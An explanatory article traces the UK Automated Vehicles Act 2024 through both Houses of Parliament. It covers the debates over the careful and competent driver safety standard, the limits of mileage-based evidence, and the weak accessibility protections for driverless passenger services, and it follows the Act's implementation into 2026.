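# The Automated Vehicles Act 2024: Passage Through the UK Parliament

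## What the bill proposed and the stages it went through

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the UK government to authorise self-driving vehicles for use on roads in Great Britain. When such a vehicle breaks a traffic law, the Act holds a company responsible instead of the human driver. The core of the scheme does not cover Northern Ireland, which has its own road traffic law. The government introduced the bill in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, on 8 November 2023. The elected House of Commons took it up in February 2024, and it received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, on 20 May 2024.

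### Why the existing law would not do

British road traffic law holds drivers responsible for what their cars do. Someone using adaptive cruise control or automatic braking must still watch the road. This works while the technology only assists the driver, but once a car can drive itself with nobody watching, the same rule would punish people for things they did not do and may not have noticed. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a "problem of passivity": people find it harder to monitor a task than to perform it, and they respond poorly to events once their attention has left the road.

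The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 had already made insurers compensate victims of self-driving vehicles directly, without the victims having to prove that anyone was at fault. It also required the Secretary of State for Transport to list the vehicles that could safely drive themselves. But its part on automated vehicles concerned insurers' liability, as the contents of UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill (HL Bill 82)* show. It did not settle who would be prosecuted if a listed car ran a red light.

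In 2018 the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government policy unit, asked the two Law Commissions to review the law on automated vehicles. The Commissions are independent bodies that advise on law reform, one for England and Wales and one for Scotland. According to the Law Commission's project page, *Automated Vehicles*, they published three consultation papers between November 2018 and December 2020. The first covered safety assurance and legal liability, the second covered passenger services, and the third drew the proposals together. The Commissions received 404 written responses, held more than 350 meetings, and reported on 26 January 2022 with 75 recommendations.

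Consultees had pressed for a clear distinction between systems that need a driver's attention and systems that do not, and most of the commissioners' scheme follows from that distinction. The government accepted the approach in its August 2022 policy paper, *Connected & Automated Mobility 2025*, in which it promised legislation on safety and legal responsibility. The King's Speech of 7 November 2023, which set out the government's programme for the session of Parliament, included the bill, and the bill was published the next day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

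### A motorway journey under the bill

A car that can drive itself only on motorways, for example, needs two government decisions before anyone can use that feature as self-driving. One is type approval, the long-standing technical check on new models. The other is authorisation, which the bill created and which depends on the self-driving test in clause 1 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]*. To pass, the car must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. A car travels "autonomously" if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. It travels "legally" if the risk of a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The first version of the bill defined "safely" as to "an acceptably safe standard", a phrase that peers soon criticised.

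The Secretary of State assesses vehicles for particular locations and circumstances, so a car might pass for motorways in daylight but fail for all other conditions. When judging safety, ministers must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles, which they consult on and lay before Parliament. They cannot authorise any vehicle until that statement is in force.

Under the bill, every authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), usually its manufacturer or software developer. The company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound, and is generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to meet the test. The car commits a traffic infraction if it does something, such as speeding, that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a human had been in control. The regulator then takes the matter up with the ASDE and can issue a compliance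 notice, order redress, impose a fine, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company is criminally liable in other circumstances, chiefly if it withholds or falsifies information relevant to safety.

A commuter who drives to the motorway and switches on the self-driving feature becomes the user-in-charge, a person who is in a position to take control of the vehicle but is not exercising it. Under clause 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2023), the user-in-charge remains responsible for insurance, roadworthiness, secure loads, children's seat belts, parking and tolls. The user-in-charge must also be awake, fit to drive and in the driving seat, and may not use a mobile phone.

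Lord Hampton, an independent peer, thought this combined the drawbacks of ordinary driving with few of the benefits. The transport minister, Lord Davies, replied to him in a follow-up letter, *Automated Vehicles Bill 2nd Reading* (2023), that some technology will work only for part of a journey, so a human has to drive the rest. While the car was driving itself, he wrote, the user-in-charge could look away from the road, for example to watch something on the car's built-in screen.

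Near the commuter's exit, the car issues a transition demand, a warning that the user-in-charge must take control within a set period. Clause 7 requires the Secretary of State to ensure, so far as reasonably practicable, that any legal user, including one with a disability, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally during this period and give a further alert when it ends. The bill does not specify how many seconds the period must last. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had found no clear evidence on how long people need. Reviews suggested that ten seconds might be adequate, but much depended on the circumstances, and the commissioners wanted each authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) to justify the time it chose.

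German law requires a user to react to "obvious circumstances", and French law requires a user to react to emergency vehicles, even without a demand from the car. The commissioners rejected both rules because they considered them too much to ask of someone whom the law directs to stop paying attention.

The immunity can continue briefly after the driver takes over. If the car hands back control when a collision is already unavoidable, the driver commits no offence for what results from the car's earlier behaviour, provided that his or her own driving after the handover meets the standard of a careful and competent driver.

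If the user-in-charge has not taken over when the period for doing so ends, they lose the immunity and are answerable as a driver from then on. The company is still responsible for the car's ability to "deal safely" with the situation. The bill left the details to later authorisation requirements, though the Law Commissions had expected at least a controlled stop in lane. If the car fails to meet those requirements, for example by swerving instead of stopping, the user-in-charge regains the immunity for any resulting offence.

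### A driverless taxi

A taxi that completes whole journeys without a driver carries only passengers, so it has no user-in-charge to receive a transition demand. The ASDE is still responsible for how the taxi drives, but a second company, the licensed no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator, must oversee the journey. For example, the regulator looks first to the ASDE if the taxi jumps a red light, while the operator must detect and respond to a breakdown in a tunnel.

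In their short overview, *Automated Vehicles*, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission expected staff in remote centres to respond to alerts from vehicles in difficulty. Oversight here does not mean driving the vehicles remotely or watching them constantly. The commissioners admitted that many questions remained unanswered, including staff boredom and the difficulty of judging distance from a flat screen. In a letter to Lord Hampton, the minister suggested that a licence applicant might have to give its ratio of staff to vehicles and its arrangements for training and rest breaks.

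The bill proposed making it a crime to run a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless it had both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence would be two years' imprisonment, or life if the vehicle killed someone. A commuter who climbed into the back seat on the motorway could commit the same offence. An automated taxi service would also need either a new passenger permit created by the bill or a licence under the ordinary taxi, private hire or bus rules.

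### The stages in each House

A bill must pass both Houses in the same words. First reading is a formality that introduces the text to the House. At second reading members debate the bill's general principles but do not amend it. In committee they go through it clause by clause and consider amendments. At report the House reviews the text as it left committee, and members can propose further changes. At third reading, the last of these stages, the Lords may still tidy the drafting, but the Commons only debates the finished text and approves or rejects it.

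The dates below come from the official list in the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) and the fuller timeline in Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), which adds the second day of the Lords committee.

| Date | House | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2023 | Lords | First reading |
| 28 November 2023 | Lords | Second reading |
| 10 and 15 January 2024 | Lords | Committee |
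| 6 February 2024 | Lords | Report |
| 19 February 2024 | Lords | Third reading |
| 20 February 2024 | Commons | First reading |
| 5 March 2024 | Commons | Second reading |
| 19 March 2024 | Commons | Public Bill Committee (two sittings) |
| 1 May 2024 | Commons | Report and third reading |
| 8 May 2024 | Lords | Consideration of Commons amendments |
| 20 May 2024 | Both | Royal Assent |

On 28 November peers agreed to send the bill to a Grand Committee, but the two committee days in January took place in the main Chamber, where members can force a vote. A Grand Committee sits in a separate room and cannot hold a division, or recorded vote, so a single objector can block an amendment. Amendment papers were headed "Grand Committee" until 15 December and "Committee" from 3 January.

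### Opening positions in the Lords

No party opposed the bill in principle on 28 November. According to Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2023), the official record of the debate, Lord Davies of Gower opened for the Conservative government. He discussed safety, connectivity and growth, and cited figures that need some care to interpret.

He told peers that 88% of road incidents involve human error. He named no source, but the figure is presumably based on the contributory factors that police officers record when they report a collision. Automation would not necessarily prevent 88% of collisions, because a tired driver and a badly designed junction can both contribute to the same crash. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, added that automation moves human error into the programming, where one mistake can affect many vehicles.

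The £42 billion figure can be traced more clearly, to a forecast by researchers at the Connected Places Catapult, Element Energy and Cambridge Econometrics, which CILT(UK)'s *UK on the cusp of a transport revolution* describes. They put the market at £41.7 billion in 2035, when 40% of new UK car sales could have self-driving capabilities. The government's announcement of the same title gave this as the value of connected and automated vehicles together. Lord Davies instead presented it as the share of an international self-driving market that the UK could capture.

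His figure of more than 38,000 new jobs by 2035 probably comes from the same source, since the announcement gave a figure of nearly 40,000. Lord Hampton attributed the number to the all-party parliamentary group on self-driving vehicles. Neither man compared it with the number of driving jobs that automation might remove.

Lord Tunnicliffe promised Labour's support but called the bill's regulations "bare-bones". He wanted a plan for the period when automated and ordinary vehicles would share the road, and he asked what ministers had discussed with the trade unions. Lord Liddle, closing for Labour, thought the bill would suit a country that could replace all its vehicles at once, but Britain faced decades of mixed traffic. He doubted that the safety benefits in those decades were as clear as the minister had claimed. Lord Davies replied that the Law Commissions had designed the framework for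 mixed traffic. On employment, he repeated the figure of 38,000 new jobs but did not address job losses.

The Liberal Democrats also welcomed the bill but had questions about it. Baroness Randerson asked how drivers would learn the new legal vocabulary, which she found "hardly consumer friendly", and whether people who had stopped driving regularly would need refresher courses. Baroness Brinton raised the issues of personal data and disabled passengers. Baroness Bowles of Berkhamsted feared that large firms would use the new duties on information to take valuable data from small suppliers, and doubted that a simple time limit could settle who was liable after a handover.

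Baroness Bowles also asked how anyone would prove that the vehicles were safer. She said British roads have about five deaths per billion miles, so a sample with 50 deaths would need ten billion miles of driving. She suggested that 100,000 vehicles covering 10,000 miles each would be enough, but that is only one billion miles, a tenth of the distance needed. She thought Britain had at most about 500 suitable vehicles. If each covered 100,000 miles a year, they would take 200 years to reach ten billion miles. Regulators will have to rely on other evidence, such as simulation, less serious incidents or foreign data. She asked whether they would accept data from abroad.

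Lord Naseby, who sat on the government benches, raised the strongest doubts about the bill itself. He was sceptical that the country needed it yet and wanted ministers to study Germany, Sweden and the United States first.

### What a minister's assurance is worth

In many of his answers, Lord Davies said "we intend" or "we expect", because the bill left so much to later regulations and guidance. Such statements are not law and do not bind later ministers, and a court applying the Act starts from its words.

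Courts may sometimes use Hansard to interpret a statute. In *Pepper v Hart* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, relaxed an old rule against doing so. A judge may consult Hansard if the legislation is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurdity, and if the statement relied on is clear and came from a minister or another promoter of the bill. The case concerned the tax due from schoolmasters whose sons attended their school at reduced fees. The schoolmasters won because a minister had told the Commons in 1976 that the tax would be based on the marginal cost of such places, which was much lower than the average cost.

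The exception is narrow, especially for a law that consists largely of powers. In the *Spath Holme* case (2001), the same court declined to use Hansard to limit the scope of a ministerial power, except in the rare case where a minister has categorically assured Parliament that a power will not be used in a particular way. A minister who says "we intend" falls well short of giving that assurance. Peers who wanted certainty therefore had reason to press for words in the bill rather than settle for a minister's promise in debate. The careful and competent driver standard began as such a promise, when Lord Davies described it on 28 November as the government's ambition. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) records that, by Royal Assent, ministers had a legal duty to frame the safety principles with a view to achieving it.

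## How the safety standard and its oversight were settled

Clause 1 referred to "an acceptably safe standard" and an "acceptably low" risk of infractions but did not specify how good a vehicle had to be. Clause 2 left that to the statement of safety principles, which ministers were to write with the single aim that road safety in Great Britain "will be better" with authorised vehicles on the roads than without them. If that aim was taken literally, a fleet that prevented a handful of deaths a year would have met it.

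Much of the argument in the Lords was about whether the bill should include the government's more demanding ambition, the careful and competent driver standard.

### Why ministers wanted the standard in guidance

The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission had consulted on three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. They found that everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but that respondents disagreed beyond that. The Commissions concluded that the choice of standard depends on which remaining risks the public will accept. They called this a political question and left it to ministers.

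Lord Davies relied on that reasoning throughout. He argued that putting the standard in statutory guidance would let ministers consult people about acceptable risk and raise the standard as the technology improved. He described the public's attitude to risk as the "only objective answer" to how safe is safe enough. Calling it objective seems generous, since a consultation collects the opinions of those who choose to reply and ministers then decide how to weigh them. Ministers could also lower the standard by changing the guidance.

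The Commons Transport Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Department for Transport, had already criticised the competent and careful standard that Labour peers spent the winter trying to get into the bill. Its report of September 2023, two months before the bill appeared, called the standard "too weak and too vague" and asked for a more demanding threshold. Grahame Morris, a Labour member of the committee, quoted the passage in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [ Lords ] (First sitting) Debate*.

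### The January amendments

Lord Liddle made the first attempt to change the safety standard, with an amendment of 7 December 2023 in UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*. It would have replaced "acceptably safe standard" in clause 1 with a level of safety equivalent to that of a careful and competent human driver. By 10 January, the first day in committee, Labour was proposing the same standard for clause 2 in an amendment from Lord Tunnicliffe.

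Lord Tunnicliffe defended the "careful and competent driver" standard with what he called the "toddler test", as Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]* (2023) records. He said that self-driving vehicles will kill people, and that when one kills a toddler, somebody will have to say something to the mother. If a careful and competent driver would also have hit the child, that person can at least give her an honest answer. He had once run a railway on which two or three people died each year, and had learned that he needed a standard he could explain on television. He rejected "better than average" because the average includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy, distracted or disqualified.

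Lord Hampton, using wording from the cyclists' charity Cycling UK, wanted "a high standard of safety", a "very low" risk of infractions, and road safety that was "significantly better for all road users". The government had told him at a meeting that too high a standard would deter companies from the British market. He replied that companies put off by higher standards perhaps should not be developing these vehicles.

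Lord Davies rejected all of these changes. He said that phrases such as "very high" were open to wide interpretation and that judges might end up deciding whether an authorisation was lawful. "Acceptably" is no more precise, and Lord Berkeley, a Labour peer, had made this point by asking "Acceptable to whom?" But ministers would consult and then decide what the government's wording meant, whereas the courts might have to interpret Lord Hampton's.

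The minister also refused to give Parliament a vote on the statement of safety principles. He thought it should take effect unless either House objected, as the Highway Code does. Lord Tunnicliffe complained that nobody ever notices the documents that go through that procedure.

Baroness Bowles asked about places beside the road, since a vehicle that swerves off the carriageway to avoid a collision may make the road safer but kill someone on a driveway. Baroness Bennett added that vehicles had killed 34 children on domestic driveways since 2001, mostly while reversing. Lord Davies answered that "road" already included pavements, but that the bill mostly did not cover private driveways. At report stage, he added that it did cover driveways open to the public.

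In the same debate, the two front benches disagreed about which standard the government had chosen. Lord Tunnicliffe concluded from clause 2 that ministers had picked the average driver. Lord Davies said that their ambition was the highest of the three standards. Lord Tunnicliffe interrupted him twice and suggested that one of them should write to the other to apologise. The government's ambition was indeed the careful and competent driver, but the bill required only better road safety, and anyone who read it without the policy papers would have reached Lord Tunnicliffe's conclusion.

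Both men considered the careful and competent driver the most demanding of the three options, although a driver who never causes an accident sounds safer. Lord Tunnicliffe found the "never causes an accident" option very hard to interpret, and later said that even the commissioners had given up on it.

### The concession at report

The government then changed its mind about the text and published its own amendments on 30 January. Peers agreed to them at report stage on 6 February. Amendment 3 added the "careful and competent" driver standard, amendment 6 named groups that ministers must consult, and amendment 7 gave both Houses a vote on the first statement. The new wording is in UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Amendments to be Moved on Report*.

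| Clause 2 | As introduced | After 6 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the principles | Road safety "will be better" than it would otherwise be | The same, plus a safety standard "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" |
| Consultees | "such representative organisations as the Secretary of State thinks fit" | The same, but they must include groups representing the industry, road users and road safety |
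| First statement | Takes effect unless a House objects | Takes effect only if both Houses approve it |
| Later versions | Take effect unless a House objects | Take effect after 40 days unless a House objects |

Lord Berkeley proposed a rival standard, under which a vehicle would have to drive well enough to pass the practical driving test with no faults. Lord Davies objected that the test is a short assessment of a novice, whereas regulators can assess an automated vehicle over thousands of miles and in rare situations. Labour backed the government's version, and Lord Berkeley withdrew his. He and Lord Hampton still wanted the word "significantly" added before "better". Lord Borwick, a Conservative, replied that there was no case law on the word and that international companies would struggle to work out what it required.

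Lord Davies promised that the statement would contain a principle on equality and fairness, so that overall gains would not come at the expense of one group of road users. In its earlier notes, the government had said only that such a principle was "likely".

The concession did not change clause 1. A vehicle still passes the self-driving test if it drives to "an acceptably safe standard". Ministers must have particular regard to the principles when they judge this, and they must frame the principles with a view to the careful and competent standard. Both duties leave ministers some discretion. Someone who challenged an authorisation in court would probably have to show that ministers had disregarded the principles or written them with a different aim. Evidence that one model drives worse than a careful human might not be enough.

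### The same argument in the Commons

Bill Esterson, who led for Labour in the Public Bill Committee on 19 March, reintroduced Lord Hampton's changes to clause 1 as amendments 19 and 20. He asked why ministers had rejected "high" and "very low" as open to interpretation but accepted "careful and competent", which appears in the Road Traffic Act 1988 without a definition and takes its meaning from case law.

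Anthony Browne, the minister, answered that "acceptable" meant acceptable to the public and Parliament, as would be set out in the statement of safety principles. He also warned that if Britain initially set the standard far too high, the industry would grow in more flexible countries. Gavin Newlands of the Scottish National Party called that remark "a bit of a warning sign". Esterson did not press the two amendments to a vote.

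On clause 2 he relied on written evidence from Cycling UK, which Parallel Parliament reproduces in part. The charity argued that an average improvement in safety can hide greater danger to some road users. For example, if automated vehicles prevented 100 deaths a year among people in cars but caused 40 more among pedestrians and cyclists, the net reduction of 60 deaths would have counted as success under the clause as introduced. The careful and competent standard helps somewhat, since a careful driver looks out for cyclists, but it also describes the vehicles' overall level of safety and does not rule out such a trade-off.

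Esterson's amendment 18 would have required ministers to publish a definition of careful and competent human drivers. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders and the Road Safety Foundation both supported it, so the demand for clarity extended beyond people who wanted stricter rules. Morris wanted the comparison to be with a driver who has the assistance systems now standard in new cars, a tougher benchmark that would rise as ordinary cars improve. The Act contains neither change.

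### What mileage can prove

Regulators also need a way to tell whether a vehicle meets the standard. Baroness Bowles's calculation at second reading shows why this is difficult. Her sample of 50 deaths would require ten billion miles of driving, but her fleet of 100,000 vehicles would cover only one billion, as would her alternative of 10,000 vehicles driving 100,000 miles each. At 10,000 miles per vehicle, it would take a million vehicles to cover ten billion miles.

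The missing factor of ten matters a good deal. Over one billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about five deaths. If the automated fleet had two, that would look like a 60% improvement, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about one time in eight by luck. Over ten billion miles, the same improvement would mean 20 deaths instead of 50, which luck cannot plausibly explain. A smaller improvement would be hard to establish even then, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have 40 deaths or fewer about one time in twelve.

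If automated vehicles caused no deaths, it would take less time to show that they were safer than human drivers. Human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering 600 million miles without a death. But 500 vehicles, the number Baroness Bowles thought Britain might have, would still take 12 years to cover that distance at 100,000 miles a year each.

These calculations all use the average driver's death rate, but the Act refers to careful and competent drivers, who presumably kill fewer people per mile. If their rate were half the average, it would take 20 billion miles of driving to reach 50 deaths.

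In committee, Baroness Bowles proposed that the safety test should include "substantial real testing on roads". Baroness Brown of Cambridge, a crossbencher, opposed this with her own calculation, which drew on research by Konstantinos Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in every 3.4 million hours, so 100 automated vehicles would have to drive day and night for 225 years to show that they were safer. They might have to start again after a software change. Lord Liddle admitted that he had thought Baroness Bowles "spot on" until he heard this. Lord Davies added that 100 hours in the rush hour would probably reveal more than 1,000 hours on empty streets. Baroness Bowles accepted that simulation was necessary, but still disliked the idea of a future without any road tests.

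Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared sooner. The Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation paper cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. This is strong evidence about injuries. It can establish very little about deaths, because at Britain's death rate human drivers would have been involved in about 0.3 deaths over that distance. The department notes that the results concern one operator and may not hold for other companies or for British roads.

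### Who would check the department's work

Under the bill, ministers write the principles, authorise the vehicles and publish a yearly report on how the vehicles perform. The agencies that do the daily work are also part of the Department for Transport. Several peers wanted someone outside the department to have a formal role.

Lord Liddle proposed a statutory advisory council in committee and again at report as amendment 28. Ministers would have had six months to set it up. Its members would have represented road users, disabled people, trade unions, industry, the emergency services and highway authorities, among others, and it would have reported regularly to Parliament. He feared that without it the companies investing in the technology would dominate rule-making. Lord Davies had already said that the government would consult trade unions and academics, and Lord Liddle saw no reason not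 to put that commitment into law.

Lord Davies objected to the cost and bureaucracy of a council with such a wide remit. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 12 contributions to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Ministerial Extracts Only)*, he had also argued in committee that it risked duplicating the work of the incident inspectors. That argument was weak, because inspectors investigate particular incidents after they happen, while the council would have advised on the rules beforehand and spoken for groups such as bus drivers, whose concerns go well beyond collisions. The minister cited an existing expert panel, but the members he listed were the RAC Foundation, the department's disability advisers, academics and engineers. He did not mention a union.

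Peers rejected the proposed council by 204 votes to 200. Labour and Liberal Democrat peers cast 175 of the votes in favour, and Conservatives cast 184 of those against. Crossbenchers supported it by 20 to 13.

The bill kept its inspectors, who can investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles and recommend improvements but do not assign blame or liability. Air, marine and rail investigators work in the same way, partly because people speak more freely when the aim is not to find someone to punish. In December Lord Liddle proposed an exception for cases in which the vehicle's technology was at fault, with a duty to lay those reports before Parliament, but the exception was not adopted.

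At report stage, Lord Berkeley tried to extend the inspectors' remit to vehicles that were never designed to pass the self-driving test. Lord Davies replied that the Law Commissions had recommended investigators for self-driving vehicles, and that these investigators would need particular expertise. If an incident involves a self-driving vehicle, the inspectors can examine every vehicle in it. They can also investigate vehicles that have lost their authorisation. A crash in which a driver relied too heavily on an ordinary driver-assistance system is outside their remit, though the lessons might well be similar.

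A general road safety investigation branch could have filled that gap. When Lord Tunnicliffe asked what had happened to the one the government had planned, Lord Davies said that, as far as he understood, it still existed. "It does not exist," Lord Tunnicliffe replied. Lord Davies later explained that he had misheard, and that the government was still considering which legislation should create it.

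Lord Berkeley also proposed that the Office of Rail and Road, which regulates rail safety and monitors England's motorways and major A roads, should advise ministers on the performance of automated vehicles and license no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operators. Baroness Randerson supported him on licensing, and thought the Civil Aviation Authority showed how an independent regulator could work. Lord Davies answered that the office did not cover the whole road network or the whole of Great Britain, and that the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency already licensed other operators. Lord Berkeley withdrew the proposal.

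### The statement of safety principles since 2024

The department first ran a call for evidence from 10 June to 1 September 2025. On 17 June 2026 the minister Simon Lightwood announced a draft statement of safety principles to the Commons (Lightwood 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

The Act lets ministers aim for a level "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the draft uses "equivalent to". The department gives three main reasons: nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, a higher standard might delay vehicles that would save lives, and a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the competent and careful driver as its minimum. Some respondents had called this standard unambitious, much as the Transport Committee had in 2023. Participants in the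 department's public workshops moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was above the level of the average driver, but they often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

The draft describes careful and competent driving as a set of behaviours under ten principles. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, respond safely to the emergency services and stay within the limits of their design. The draft, too, sets no numerical target, because Britain will have too few self-driving vehicles in the next few years to produce statistically meaningful results, and collision figures arrive too late to help with a decision about authorisation.

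As a result, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency have partly revived Lord Berkeley's driving test. They have adapted the framework that driving examiners use so that they can assess how an automated vehicle behaves. They will use it first for commercial pilot schemes, and the department expects it to help with authorisation later.

The draft includes the fairness principle that Lord Davies promised, but in softer words. Vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This seems to allow some increase in risk for a group if it is proportionate, whereas Lord Tunnicliffe had understood the principle in committee to mean that there should be no losers. Under another principle, which comes close to the definition that Esterson wanted, the data developers use to compare a vehicle with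 human drivers should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules. The draft does not cover the handover to a user-in-charge, which is left to other parts of the regulations.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and full implementation of the Act is expected in the second half of 2027, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The statement was still a draft when the consultation closed. Because of amendment 7, both Houses must approve the final version before ministers can authorise any vehicle.

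## What was argued and conceded on accessibility and data

Ministers gave way on the safety standard but made almost no substantive changes to the bill on accessibility or data. Peers who pressed them on these subjects received meetings, assurances and the promise of an advisory panel.

### How a permit displaces taxi and bus law

Under section 83 of the Act (clause 83 of the bill), a vehicle running under a passenger permit does not count "for any purpose" as a taxi, a private hire vehicle or a public service vehicle (the legal category that includes buses). The permit replaces the usual licence and specifies the areas, vehicles, period and any conditions.

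Local bodies keep a veto over passenger services. A taxi-like service needs the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it may operate, and a bus-like service needs the consent of any body that runs a bus franchise there. If they don't answer within six weeks, or refuse without giving written reasons, the law treats them as having agreed.

Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat who uses a wheelchair, feared that existing protections for disabled passengers would lapse along with the licences. Many of these protections depend on whether a vehicle is legally a taxi, a private hire vehicle or a bus. Under the Equality Act 2010, taxi and private hire drivers must carry assistance dogs, and separate regulations require most buses to have a wheelchair space and a ramp or lift. If an automated minibus is not legally a bus, the rules for buses do not obviously apply to it.

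Peers debated removing clause 83. Lord Davies replied that it was uncertain how the old laws applied to self-driving vehicles, and that relying on them alone could leave gaps. He said the clause was never intended to undermine access to public transport, but this did not address Baroness Brinton's concern about its effect.

Clause 87 replaces the old rules with two duties. Before granting a permit, the authority must consider whether the permit is likely to improve understanding of how to design and provide these services for older or disabled passengers. Every permit must also require its holder to publish reports, in particular on what the holder does to meet those passengers' needs and to safeguard passengers generally. Neither duty requires a vehicle that a wheelchair user can board.

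### Lord Holmes's amendments

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who is blind, wanted ministers to write a statement of accessibility principles alongside the safety principles. In committee, he called for a "golden thread" of accessibility from booking to arrival. His example of where this fails, recorded by Parallel Parliament, was a railway station marked on the map as fully accessible. It has wide gates, audio announcements and lifts to the platform, but a wheelchair user cannot board the train.

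Lord Davies thought a second set of principles would overlap with the first. He said companies seeking authorisation would have to submit an "assessment of fair outcomes", including their plans to avoid bias in their data, and that the bill already gave "scope" to consider accessibility at every stage. Lord Holmes answered that "scope is not actuality". He withdrew his amendment and promised to do more drafting before the report stage.

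At report stage on 6 February 2024, peers considered a longer list.

| Amendment | What it would have done | Lord Davies's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Apply accessibility principles to every authorised vehicle | It would cover private cars, lorries and even tractors |
| 18 and 20 | Require passenger services to use accessible vehicles | Adapting the whole fleet would make the British market unviable |
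| 19 | Carry over the accessibility rules for taxis, private hire vehicles and buses | Those rules fall largely on the human driver |
| 21 | Require consultation with disability groups before each permit | Too onerous, and the groups could comment on national standards instead |
| 22 | Require each permit to improve understanding of accessibility | Authorities could not guarantee it |
| 27 | Require the government to commission research every year | Too general to enforce |

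These objections rested partly on how new the industry was. Lord Davies said that nobody yet knew what services companies would offer, and that broad requirements might prevent the industry from developing at all, which would not help disabled people either.

His point about drivers holds for taxis more than for buses. A driverless taxi has nobody to help a passenger with a wheelchair, so the driver's duty to help has to be rewritten. But the bus regulations are mostly about how the vehicle is built, and a driverless bus can still have a ramp.

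He also said the government did not require every conventional taxi and private hire vehicle to be accessible. That is true of national law, although London licenses only wheelchair-accessible taxis. The comparison with automated vehicles works better for private hire cars, most of which are ordinary saloons, and officials now expect most automated services to resemble private hire.

Lord Borwick, another Conservative, pointed out that most developers were fitting their systems to existing mass-produced cars. Lord Holmes accepted the difficulty but said it did not excuse inaccessible software, which companies had built from scratch and could have made usable by blind or learning-disabled people from the start.

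Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted the minister to say that General Motors already had an accessible vehicle on the streets of San Francisco. The official record names it as "Wayve", the name of an unrelated British company. He probably meant the Cruise WAV, a wheelchair-accessible prototype from General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits the previous October, so the market was less ready than he suggested.

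Lord Tunnicliffe said that Labour was "pretty sympathetic" to the amendments but would listen to the minister first. Lord Holmes called the situation "desperately disappointing" but withdrew his amendment. Lord Liddle's proposal for an advisory council lost by four votes later that afternoon, so a vote on accessibility might well have been close.

Labour proposed a narrower measure in the Commons committee on 19 March. New clause 2, which TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 85* (2024) reproduces in part, would have added a section to the Equality Act allowing but not requiring ministers to make regulations about information for disabled passengers in automated services. The clause did not become part of the Act.

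### What became of the promises

Lord Davies had promised that the government would set up an accessibility advisory panel before launching the permit scheme and develop national minimum accessibility standards for permits. Neither of these two main promises is in the Act. He had also promised to consider how standard permit conditions could follow the spirit of the Equality Act.

The panel has now been set up, and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles lists ten members, including researchers, an NHS mobility specialist and two current members of the Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee, the department's statutory adviser. They aim to meet every six to eight weeks.

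The panel has a smaller role than Lord Davies described in January 2024, when he told peers it would "advise on the granting of permits". Its terms of reference give it no formal part in that process, and cite legal advice that its role is advisory and cannot bind the Secretary of State. That advice explains why the panel cannot decide applications, but not why officials could not ask for its opinion on each one.

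The national standards have not appeared. *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026), which came into force on 15 May 2026, set a maximum permit length of five years and procedures for renewal, suspension and review, but contain no accessibility standards. In its *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), the Department for Transport instead promises non-statutory guidance on best practice, which the panel will help shape.

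The department had asked what companies should report about older and disabled passengers, and 125 people and organisations replied. Their suggestions included the number of trips that used a ramp, how often automatic ramps failed, waiting times and complaints. One local authority wanted each company to name the disability groups it had consulted and show what it had changed as a result. The government said these answers would inform its guidance but did not commit to any particular figure.

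A company can still lose its permit if it breaches a condition, including the duty to publish reports. Pilot permits will last only about 12 to 18 months, so officials can ask for more at each renewal. They will not be able to impose fines until the rest of the Act is in force.

Licensing authorities may have more influence than the panel. The Act does not limit their grounds for refusing consent, and the government's guidance for them, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), lists support for local accessibility as something they may want to consider. An authority that wants wheelchair-accessible vehicles could refuse consent for a service without them, provided it gives its reasons in time.

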